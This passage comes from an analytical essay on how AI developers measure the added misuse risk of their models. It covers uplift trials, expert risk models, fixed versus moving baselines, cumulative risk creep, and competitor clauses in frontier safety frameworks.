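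The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. Forty per cent of those with language models never uploaded a picture, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and a novice could not spot the errors. But the participants who used the models most did no better at the cell task, so more use alone would probably not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

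Claude Opus 4 was among the models in both this trial and Anthropic's. Someone who looked only at the written plans would conclude that it more than doubled what a novice could do, while someone who looked only at the core laboratory tasks would conclude that language models did not help. An attacker needs both a plan and the skill to carry it out, so a much better plan is of little use to someone who still fails at the laboratory work.

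Results like these also go out of date quickly. A 2023 experiment with a similar design to Anthropic's found no significant difference between plans written with and without language models, and two years later Anthropic measured a multiple of 2.5. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the newest model in their trial was six months old. Anthropic ran two more uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In one, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with the new model, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's results.

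### Asking experts instead

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a method that does not need a new trial for every model. The team, at SaferAI, first estimates the risk in a world where attackers make little or no use of AI, and then how AI changes it. They split the risk from an attack into four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

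Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The yearly damage is $4 million. With a new model, there are 25 groups, each makes eight attempts a year, 6% succeed, and each success does $1.2 million of damage. The yearly damage is now $14.4 million, so the model has added $10.4 million. An uplift trial would measure only the rise in the success rate from 4% to 6%, a factor of 1.5, while total damage has grown by a factor of 3.6.

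For the estimate without AI, Murray and colleagues use base rates (how often such events have happened in the past), incident reports and case studies. An expert then reviews the figures. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert and rewrote the reasons to match. He disputed all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved a single reviewer in a field with plentiful records. It also tested the figures without AI, which are easier to estimate than those with AI.

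To estimate what AI adds, the team takes about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark, a standard set of problems for testing models. It asks experts to assume that a given task is the hardest a model can solve, then estimate, for example, the probability that a criminal group with that model would develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. A computer simulation repeatedly draws values from their ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage. When a new model comes out, the developer can use its benchmark score to look up the estimated risk.

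Experts can spend up to a month working part-time on one scenario, so Murray and colleagues also tried having a language model play five different experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and presents the results as a starting point, not a forecast. In one ransomware scenario, the possibility of very large losses skewed the human experts' estimates so much that the average lay above the middle half of the range. Two developers could therefore report quite different risks from the same expert answers if one quoted the average and the other the median.

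Murray and colleagues also assume that the number of attackers does not depend on the chance of success, although they expect more people to try an attack that becomes easier. Because of this assumption, and because the method handles rare, extreme losses poorly, it probably understates the risk in some scenarios.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

Base rates help little in estimating the risk of engineered pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% under the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test.

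The institute's 0.3% baseline is a forecast for 2028 that includes whatever AI the experts expected by then, whereas SaferAI's baseline leaves AI out. Subtracting 0.3% from 1.5% therefore gives the effect of AI being more capable than the experts expected.

OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, though most participants had thought that AI would not do so until after 2030. The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

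GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts a trial result into an estimate of risk, using a model with six factors, including the number of people with the means and intent to attack and the number who would die. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report estimates that this would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year, and stresses that the uncertainty is high.

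That estimate gives an idea of how precise a trial has to be. GovAI associates a ten-point rise in the success rate with a sixfold increase in risk. In Hong and colleagues' trial of 153 people, a rise of that size from the internet group's 6.6% would have almost tripled the odds of success, but the trial would still have missed it roughly three times in ten. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

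Experts did not predict that trial well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish with the internet alone and 27% with language models. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After learning the result, the group lowered its median forecast of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They thought a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would imply about twice the risk of an outbreak.

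AI matched virologists on a written test years sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory less than forecasters expected. A developer therefore cannot correct for both errors by moving every expert estimate in the same direction.

### Participants who already use AI

An internet-only control group must not use AI, which is hard to ensure when search engines put AI answers at the top of the page. Hong and colleagues gave participants their own laptops and phones, blocked every AI tool that they knew of, and let people read online forums but not post questions. They also banned study at home. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI in up to a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

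Widespread use of a model by the control group would make the model look safer than it is. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, so the model doubles the success rate. If 30% of the control group secretly use the model, 13% of that group will succeed, and the model will appear to raise the success rate by a factor of only about 1.5. A larger trial would not remove this error.

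Successfully blocking the control group from using AI can cause the opposite error, making the model appear to help more than it does. People who normally ask a chatbot may be out of practice at finding and comparing sources themselves, and may do worse than a novice in 2023 would have done. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in language models before dividing them into groups. This made the groups comparable, but it meant the control group had prepared with a tool it could not use in the study.

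A developer can avoid some of this by reusing old results. For a set of questions about biological weapons, Anthropic compared its 2025 models with answers that novices and specialists had given in the summer of 2024. This works as long as the questions and the marking stay the same. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, Deloitte had updated its scoring, so it had to mark the plans from an earlier round again before Anthropic could use them for comparison. Old results also can't provide a baseline for a new task that the earlier control group never attempted.

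## Fixed and moving baselines, and how small increases add up

A developer compares its model with the past if it keeps AI away from its control group, and with the present if it lets the group use whatever tools they already use. The two results may be close for a single release, but they diverge over several years because the present comes to include every model that any developer has released in the meantime.

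In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum gave reasons for and against each approach. A fixed baseline gives developers a clear standard and lets readers compare results from 2024 and 2026. But a developer that uses one may fall behind rivals with looser safeguards, and the Forum doubts that any company could keep using a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international standards. The Forum also objects to a fixed baseline because threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

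The competitive objection would hold even if a fixed baseline measured risk perfectly. The other objection, about accuracy, is easier to answer. Suppose 2 in 100 novices could complete a harmful task in 2023, cheaper laboratory equipment has since raised this to 3, and a new model raises it to 4. A developer measuring from 2023 would attribute a rise of two percentage points to AI, which caused only one of them. The developer could correct this error by updating everything in the baseline except the AI.

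With a moving baseline, a developer counts only what its model adds to what is already possible. The Forum calls this "marginal risk assessment", although measuring from a fixed baseline also gives a marginal figure. The result reflects current conditions, but the Forum sees two dangers. An irresponsible company can raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. Many models can also add a lot of risk together, even if each adds too little to cross a threshold. The Forum calls this second danger "risk creep".

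### Twenty small increases

Imagine that the yearly risk of some catastrophe is 10 in 10,000, and that each new model may add up to 5% to whatever the risk is when it comes out. The first model can raise the risk to 10.5. The second can add 5% of 10.5, which is slightly more. If every release uses its full allowance, then after n releases:

risk = starting risk × 1.05^n

| Releases | Risk per 10,000 | Rise since the start | Added by the latest release |
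|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 22% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 28% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 63% | 0.78 |
| 20 | 26.5 | 165% | 1.26 |

After twenty releases, the risk is 2.65 times its starting level, even though every release followed the rule. The twentieth model adds two and a half times as much risk as the first, but both increases count the same under the rule. Under a fixed limit of 25% above the starting point, or 12.5 in 10,000, the first four models would pass and the fifth would not.

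The 5% rule also doesn't limit how often companies release models. Five companies that each release four models a year would make all twenty releases in one year. A company whose new model adds 10% would fail the test, but it could pass by releasing the same improvement in two stages.

Some of this growth comes from writing the limit as a percentage. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If each release could add 0.5 in 10,000, twenty releases would double the risk instead of multiplying it by 2.65, but the total would still have no upper limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk", though it accepts that comparing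 a new model with others can help judge a particular release.

Tests would probably miss the individual steps. Suppose that novices' success rate at a dangerous task starts at 10% and rises in line with the risk. Researchers would need nearly 58,000 people in each group of a trial to detect the first increase, from 10% to 10.5%, but only about 80 in each group to detect the whole increase, from 10% to 26.5%. A developer that tested each model only against the previous one could truthfully report "no significant increase" twenty times in a row.

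Multiplying the test results together would not reliably recover the total, because small errors compound too. If each test measured 3% growth when the true figure was 5%, the developer would calculate that risk had risen 1.8 times instead of 2.65 times. The only reliable way to measure how much risk has changed since 2023 is to compare today's models directly with the conditions of 2023, but nobody can fully recreate those conditions.

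Williams and colleagues call this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" dynamic. In their April 2026 review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues add that shifting baselines that each company chooses for itself can create a false sense of safety. Small increases in risk can add up in a similar way for medical devices when makers compare new products with ones already on sale.

But a moving baseline does not have to let risk creep up. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This baseline moves with the state of the art, but it permits no increase at any step, so there are no small increases to add up. The principle would be harder to apply to AI. Replacing an old train with an equally safe one leaves a railway's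 total risk unchanged, but a new AI model usually joins the older ones, so it can add risk even if it is no worse than any of them.

### When a fixed limit stops the wrong model

Suppose the risk has already risen from 10 to 13 in 10,000 because an open-weight model turned out to be more dangerous than its developer had thought. Another company now wants to release a model with good safeguards that would add 0.1. The total would then be 31% above the starting point, so a limit of 25% would rule out the release. But withholding the model would only keep the risk at 13 instead of 13.1. If the company reported the 31% as its own model's risk, it would be counting risk that exists whether or not it releases the model.

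Withholding the model could even make things worse, because some people would use a riskier model instead and defenders would lose a tool for finding and fixing software flaws. The limit is also unfair to latecomers, because the developers that released first, whether careful or not, have used up the allowance.

A fixed limit can also be too loose. Bengio and colleagues list several ways for a society to make itself harder to attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. If measures like these cut the starting risk from 10 to 5, the limit would still be 12.5. AI models could then multiply the risk by two and a half before anyone had to stop, erasing the benefit of the measures. Under the 5% rule, the next model could add only 0.25, so a moving baseline preserves more of the improvement.

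Measuring from a fixed baseline does not limit the total risk either if each developer assesses only its own model. This matters most for loss of control. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control, unlike crime or terrorism, has no baseline, since without AI there is nothing to lose control of. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, a second such model could double the probability. Twenty of them would bring it to 18% if their risks were independent. Yet each developer would report 1%, because it would compare only its own model with a world that has no advanced AI.

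Misuse is different, because an attacker who already has one good model may gain little from nineteen similar ones. So a fixed baseline reliably stops risk from creeping up only when someone compares the combined risk of all the models with the starting point.

### Before AI, or after it

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, draw a related distinction. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each new model look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

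Alaga and Chen distinguish baselines by what they contain, while the Forum distinguishes them by whether they change. The two distinctions usually coincide, but a developer could update a pre-AI baseline to reflect cheaper laboratory equipment, or freeze a post-AI baseline at the best models of 2025. The year 2023 is also a slightly awkward choice to represent a world before AI, since OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous model available, so a single reckless release is enough to raise it.

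Koessler and colleagues ask whether a post-AI baseline should include the company's own existing systems or only those of its competitors. If it includes the company's own, each release makes the next one look safer. They also ask whether it should include models that the company expects competitors to release. If every company did this, each could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

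A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines or on protecting the electricity grid needs the pre-AI comparison, which shows how much more dangerous AI has made the world. A company with a finished model needs the post-AI comparison, which shows what its release will change. But each company's release can change almost nothing on its own, even when the total harm is large.

Williams and colleagues illustrate this with someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. That argument is not always a legal defence, and some courts would still hold every company liable.

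*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects to the whole concept of marginal risk. It compares AI developers who excuse a risk because others are already taking it to a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. One reply considers three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. The first developer adds 80 percentage points, the second adds 16 and the third only 3.2, even though all three are equally dangerous.

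These examples are most persuasive for accidents and loss of control, where each careless organisation is a separate source of danger. They are weaker for misuse. If a terrorist already has a capable model without safeguards, a second similar model may add very little risk, and a developer that reports a small increase may be reporting it accurately.

### What reporting both would settle

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer could also report its results against both baselines, which would often be enough to decide what to do.

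| Rise before this release | Rise from this release | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Release |
| Small | Large | Hold back, or add safeguards |
| Large | Large | Hold back, or add safeguards |
| Large | Small | Disputed |

In the disputed case, two people could accept both figures and still disagree. One would say the total is already too high, so nobody should add to it. The other would say holding back this model would greatly hurt its developer and leave the danger almost unchanged. They disagree about who should act when no single release is to blame, and more measurement would not settle that.

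Reporting both figures is still worthwhile, because a developer that publishes only one can choose the baseline that makes its model look safer, and readers may not notice. With both figures, readers can at least see when a case is disputed. This requires a second comparison, and the pre-AI one is hard to run now that most people use AI.

An open question for Ziosi and colleagues is how to compare risks and account for their accumulation across the whole industry when developers measure risk in different ways. They classify this as a shortcoming in implementation, a label they use where experts broadly agree on what to do but have not done it. The label seems optimistic, given that the Forum found serious objections to both approaches and left the choice between them open.

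The part of Alaga and Chen's advice that is relevant to the disputed case is to prepare to reduce aggregate risk. But a developer can reduce only its own contribution. If most of the increase comes from other companies' models, following the advice fully will hardly reduce the total.

### Models that nobody can recall

A moving baseline can fall as well as rise. Suppose 4 in 100 novices can complete a harmful task with the models already available, and a new online model raises this to 6. If its developer discovers the problem and shuts the model down, the figure returns to 4. If the developer had published the weights, the figure would stay at 6, and the next company could raise it to 7 and accurately report an increase of one.

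Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 points out that nobody can ensure they receive safety updates. Every later post-AI baseline therefore includes what the model makes possible. The risk can still fall if defences improve, for instance when software companies fix the flaws that a model can exploit.

This makes mistakes more serious. A company that underestimates the danger of an online model can correct the error later, but the same error about an open-weight model becomes part of the comparison for its successors. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore opposes basing an open-weight release on a comparison with the developer's previous one, which it calls a "slippery slope". Yet the *International AI Safety Report* found a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged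 against existing alternatives, including closed models, so the baseline would move even for the releases that are hardest to reverse.

Bengio and colleagues put closed models less than a year ahead of open-weight ones. If that gap holds, a developer that shuts down a dangerous closed model may lower the baseline only until an open-weight model catches up.

Developers also have to find out where the baseline is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how difficult this is when thousands of models, built in different ways, are in circulation and new ones keep arriving. Testing what a model can do with its safeguards deliberately removed takes a lot of computing power, and an assessor would have to repeat the test for every serious candidate. Download counts are a poor shortcut, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that the ten most downloaded open-weight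 models differed substantially in their abilities and risks.

### Scrutiny by distance from the frontier

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposed matching the scrutiny of an open-weight model to its position relative to the best closed models. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu, developed the framework jointly.

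A model that exceeds the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing before release, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. A model level with the frontier would go through standardised tests and follow shared safety guidance. A model well below it would need only simplified evaluation, with the community and industry largely governing themselves. The reasoning is that a model adds little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

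This is a practical way to share out scarce testing effort, and it spares small developers from rules meant for large ones. But the closed frontier is a moving baseline, so a model that needs standardised tests this year could qualify for the lightest treatment next year just because closed models have improved.

The comparison can also mislead because closed models have safeguards that their developers control. Suppose 10 in 100 novices would succeed with the best closed model if it had no safeguards, but only 3 in 100 succeed with the public version. An open-weight model that lets 6 in 100 succeed is well below the frontier in ability, yet it doubles the number of novices who succeed. Tse and colleagues recognise this difference elsewhere in the framework, where they call for lower capability thresholds for open-weight models and want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could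 get out of a model by retraining it.

They also keep some limits that do not depend on the frontier. If a model crosses a "red line", an unacceptable outcome in an area such as biological or cyber attack, its developer should suspend the release. These fixed limits partly make up for the moving baseline, but a developer is more likely to fail to notice that its model has crossed a red line if the model has qualified for simplified evaluation.

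For models that are neither clearly acceptable nor unacceptable, Tse and colleagues recommend releasing in stages. Their example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access, including through an online service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives the developer a chance to find problems before it publishes the weights, which it cannot undo.

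Tse and colleagues accept that small increases across successive releases can compound even when each looks acceptable. They ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend means the release threshold should change. They don't specify an interval or a starting date, so a developer could satisfy the recommendation by looking back only as far as its previous model.

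## What developers do when a rival has weaker safeguards

If a developer uses a moving baseline, a rival's dangerous model changes how much risk the developer's own model appears to add. Some frameworks also have a competitor clause, which lets the developer change its safeguards according to what rivals do. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks compared their models with rivals' in this way, some openly and some by implication.

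Developers have a reason to want this freedom, because safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its most capable models during training and testing takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. A rival without such monitoring avoids that expense.

### Six clauses

The table gives the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's. For the other four companies, it gives the wording as of October 2025, which they may have revised since.

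| Developer | Trigger | Change | Conditions | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has a clear lead, or all close rivals have strong safeguards | It strengthens its safeguards and delays models if necessary | Clear or strong evidence about rivals | If it relies on marginal risk, how rivals compare and how that affected its decision |
| OpenAI | A rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | It may lower the safeguards it requires in that area | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, and safeguards still stricter than the rival's | Public acknowledgement, and information showing that its safeguards are still stricter |
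| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with similar abilities have weaker security | It may adjust its recommended security level | None in the clause | None in the clause |
| Meta | The attack could happen without this particular model | The model does not reach the critical threshold | None in the clause | None in the clause |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | It may rate the model's capability lower | None in the clause | None in the clause |
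| Amazon | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | The model does not reach the threshold | None in the clause | None in the clause |

At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, rivals' models can affect whether the company classes its own model as dangerous. OpenAI's clause applies later, when the company decides how well to protect a model. Outsiders may notice when a company relaxes a promised safeguard, because it has to change something, but there is no such change to notice when a model never reaches a threshold.

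Meta classes a model as critical only if the attack "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release equally capable models, either of which is enough for an attack. Neither model is critical, because the attack could still happen with the other, even though withholding both would prevent it. Meta may apply the test less literally, but Williams and colleagues found it unclear how the company applies it. Meta also weighs a model's benefits when deciding how to release one below the critical threshold. If that leads it to release a model with light safeguards, other companies can cite that model as a reason to weaken their own safeguards.

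Google DeepMind has narrowed its clause on rivals' safeguards. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. In September it removed that line but kept the provision on the security of model weights, reasoning that protecting one model achieves little if thieves can get an equivalent elsewhere.

When OpenAI added its clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that suggests, since it allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards only under certain conditions. But Fortune's reading is possible, because the clause covers Critical models, which OpenAI's usual rule is to stop developing until it has specified adequate safeguards.

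OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The group considers, among other factors, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but the framework does not apply the clause's conditions to this step. A rival's careless release could therefore influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI announcing an exception.

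The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act appears to let a developer compare itself with open-weight models when it decides how to secure its weights, according to Williams and colleagues. They found it less clear whether a developer may do the same when it chooses safeguards against misuse.

### OpenAI's framework since the summer

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced its April 2025 framework by early November 2026. In August, the company wrote that it would "evolve" the document, and on 1 September it still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of announcements, shows no new version between 7 October and 9 November. The planned revision could still change or remove the clause.

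OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties, has a stricter rule. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures have sufficiently reduced that risk. The rule has no exception for what rivals do. However, OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, so the rule limits the clause only if the company decides this without considering its competitors.

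Both of OpenAI's frameworks use a fixed 2021 baseline for help to novices with biological weapons, and Anthropic uses a fixed 2023 baseline for novel biological weapons, so newer models from rivals cannot make these thresholds harder to reach. Rivals become relevant later, when a company decides how to respond to a model that has crossed a threshold. At that stage, both companies leave room for a baseline that moves.

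### Anthropic reverses its starting point

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help defend against it. Even then, Anthropic would have loosened the restrictions only in consultation with governments.

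In October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception so that it no longer required an emergency or a bad actor. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the company's commitment to pause dangerous development as unconditional.

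Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, it starts with a lower minimum and adds stronger measures if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause.

The minimum consists largely of protections that Anthropic already had, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, exemptions for trusted users, and controls against theft of the weights. Anthropic promises to keep these or better ones whatever its rivals do. It now lists security strong enough to stop theft by the most capable states only as a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any existing safeguard.

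An appendix to the July version lists what could oblige Anthropic to do more. Two of the commitments apply to "highly capable models", Anthropic's term for models above its threshold for automated research.

- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
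- Competitors have such models or will soon have them, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of these competitors can make strong arguments for safety. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, again delaying if necessary.
- A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

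The reversal matters most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing. Under the 2024 clause, the company had to keep its stronger safeguards unless it concluded that a rival was careless. Now the lower minimum applies unless Anthropic has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, in which case it has to match them. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

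A condition that requires evidence about every close rival is hard to meet. If there are five rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of producing convincing evidence of its safety, all five will do so only about 33% of the time. A single secretive company would release Anthropic from the obligation to match the others. Anthropic could still choose to be more cautious, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover.

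The commitment about having a lead may soon apply. It covers a model that Anthropic expects to develop imminently, and in November the company stated that it had met its research threshold because of the progress it expected. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close to such a model, which would require knowing a good deal about competitors' unreleased work.

### Who must approve the argument

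Anthropic has added a procedure for decisions based on marginal risk. It applies when the company concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its contribution to that risk is relatively small. In the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months, Anthropic must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its conclusion. It must also describe any benefits of going ahead and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

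If the argument about rivals plays a "major role" in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the decision and inform both bodies afterwards. The extra approval is a real check, but the company judges for itself whether the argument played a major role.

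Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy but came to see it more favourably. They consider three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise and paused when necessary, which in its view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and relied on the footnote, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and published more about the risks, which they think was preferable. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

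They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the new disclosures. Anthropic could have avoided part of this loss by making more promises that do not depend on what rivals do. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of spending or staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability. It is an improvement to be more honest that a promise is conditional, but that does not show that the new minimum is high enough.

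### Have developers used these clauses?

In its July policy, Anthropic wrote that a situation in which one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue without strong ones "has not yet arisen". This suggests that Anthropic had not needed its old exception.

OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause. In August it responded to Astra by strengthening its safeguards. It tightened its monitoring and the isolation of its research systems, and paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The clauses of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon contain no promise to disclose their use, so outsiders could infer little from those companies' silence.

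### Three things to establish about a rival

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's 2024 clause rest on the same inference, that lowering one's own safeguards will add little risk if a rival's model is equally dangerous and less protected. Williams and colleagues break this into three steps. The developer has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the developer's own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. They found that the frameworks did not explain how companies would take any of these steps.

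Developers have difficulty establishing what a rival's model can do because they are often unsure about their own, as Anthropic was about Claude Opus 4. They may have only published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. Companies have sometimes tested each other's models, which could help. If a developer overestimates a rival's model, it may lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

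Safeguards are hard to see from outside. A company may keep them secret so that attackers cannot study them. Testers who question the model will see some refusals, but may learn nothing about the checks made before its release. Two companies can also achieve the same protection with different techniques. Developers seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure a rival's reliably.

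Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI, in an essay of 30 November 2026, said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Yet OpenAI's clause requires it to "rigorously confirm" that a rival lacks comparable safeguards. If OpenAI took that requirement literally, it could rarely use the clause except in response to an open-weight model.

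For the last step, a developer has to decide what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. OpenAI's framework does not define "meaningfully", and Anthropic did not define "small". The developer must also work out which safeguards it can lower, and by how much, without increasing the total risk meaningfully.

If a developer is 80% confident in each of its three conclusions and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 51%. In practice the errors may not be independent, because a company that wants to cut costs or launch sooner has a motive to overestimate its rival's model, underestimate its rival's safeguards and underestimate the effect of lowering its own.

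### A hundred would-be attackers

Even if a developer is right about its rival, misuse stays at the same level only if, according to Williams and colleagues, attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

Suppose that 100 people want to carry out an attack and 30 of them know of a rival's unguarded model. Anyone with an unguarded model has a 1% chance of success. The other 70 use a better-known model that is just as capable but has safeguards, and each has a 0.1% chance. The expected number of successes is:

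30 × 1% + 70 × 0.1% = 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37

If the better-known model loses its safeguards, each of the 100 attackers has a 1% chance of succeeding, and the expected number of successful attacks rises to 1.0. That is 2.7 times as many as before, because most attackers had not been using what was already available. A developer that only compared the two models would miss this increase and find that its own added nothing.

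| Attackers who know of the rival's model | Successes with safeguards | Successes without them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 90 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The inference is exactly right only in the last row. In the row for 90, a developer might reasonably call the increase small, though it is still about 10% of the total.

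Some attackers who know about an open-weight model may also be unable to use it, because it may require expensive hardware and some technical skill. If 10 of the 30 informed attackers cannot run it and use the better-known, guarded model instead, expected successes start at 0.28 rather than 0.37. Removing the guarded model's safeguards still raises the figure to 1.0, so those safeguards are preventing even more harm than if all 30 could run the open-weight model.

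Using two models together can increase the risk, because one may be good at a step where the other is weak. Suppose all 100 attackers know of the rival's model, so that the table shows no increase. If access to both unguarded models gives each attacker a 1.5% chance of success, expected successes rise from 1.0 to 1.5.

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's would not prevent most of this increase. Suppose OpenAI lowers them until an attacker has a 0.9% chance of succeeding with its model, slightly less than the 1% chance with the rival's. With 30 informed attackers, expected successes rise from 0.37 to 0.93. OpenAI's safeguards would still be stricter than the rival's, but lowering them would have added nearly as much harm as removing them altogether. The condition against meaningfully increasing overall risk would prevent this, but it is also the hardest condition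 to check.

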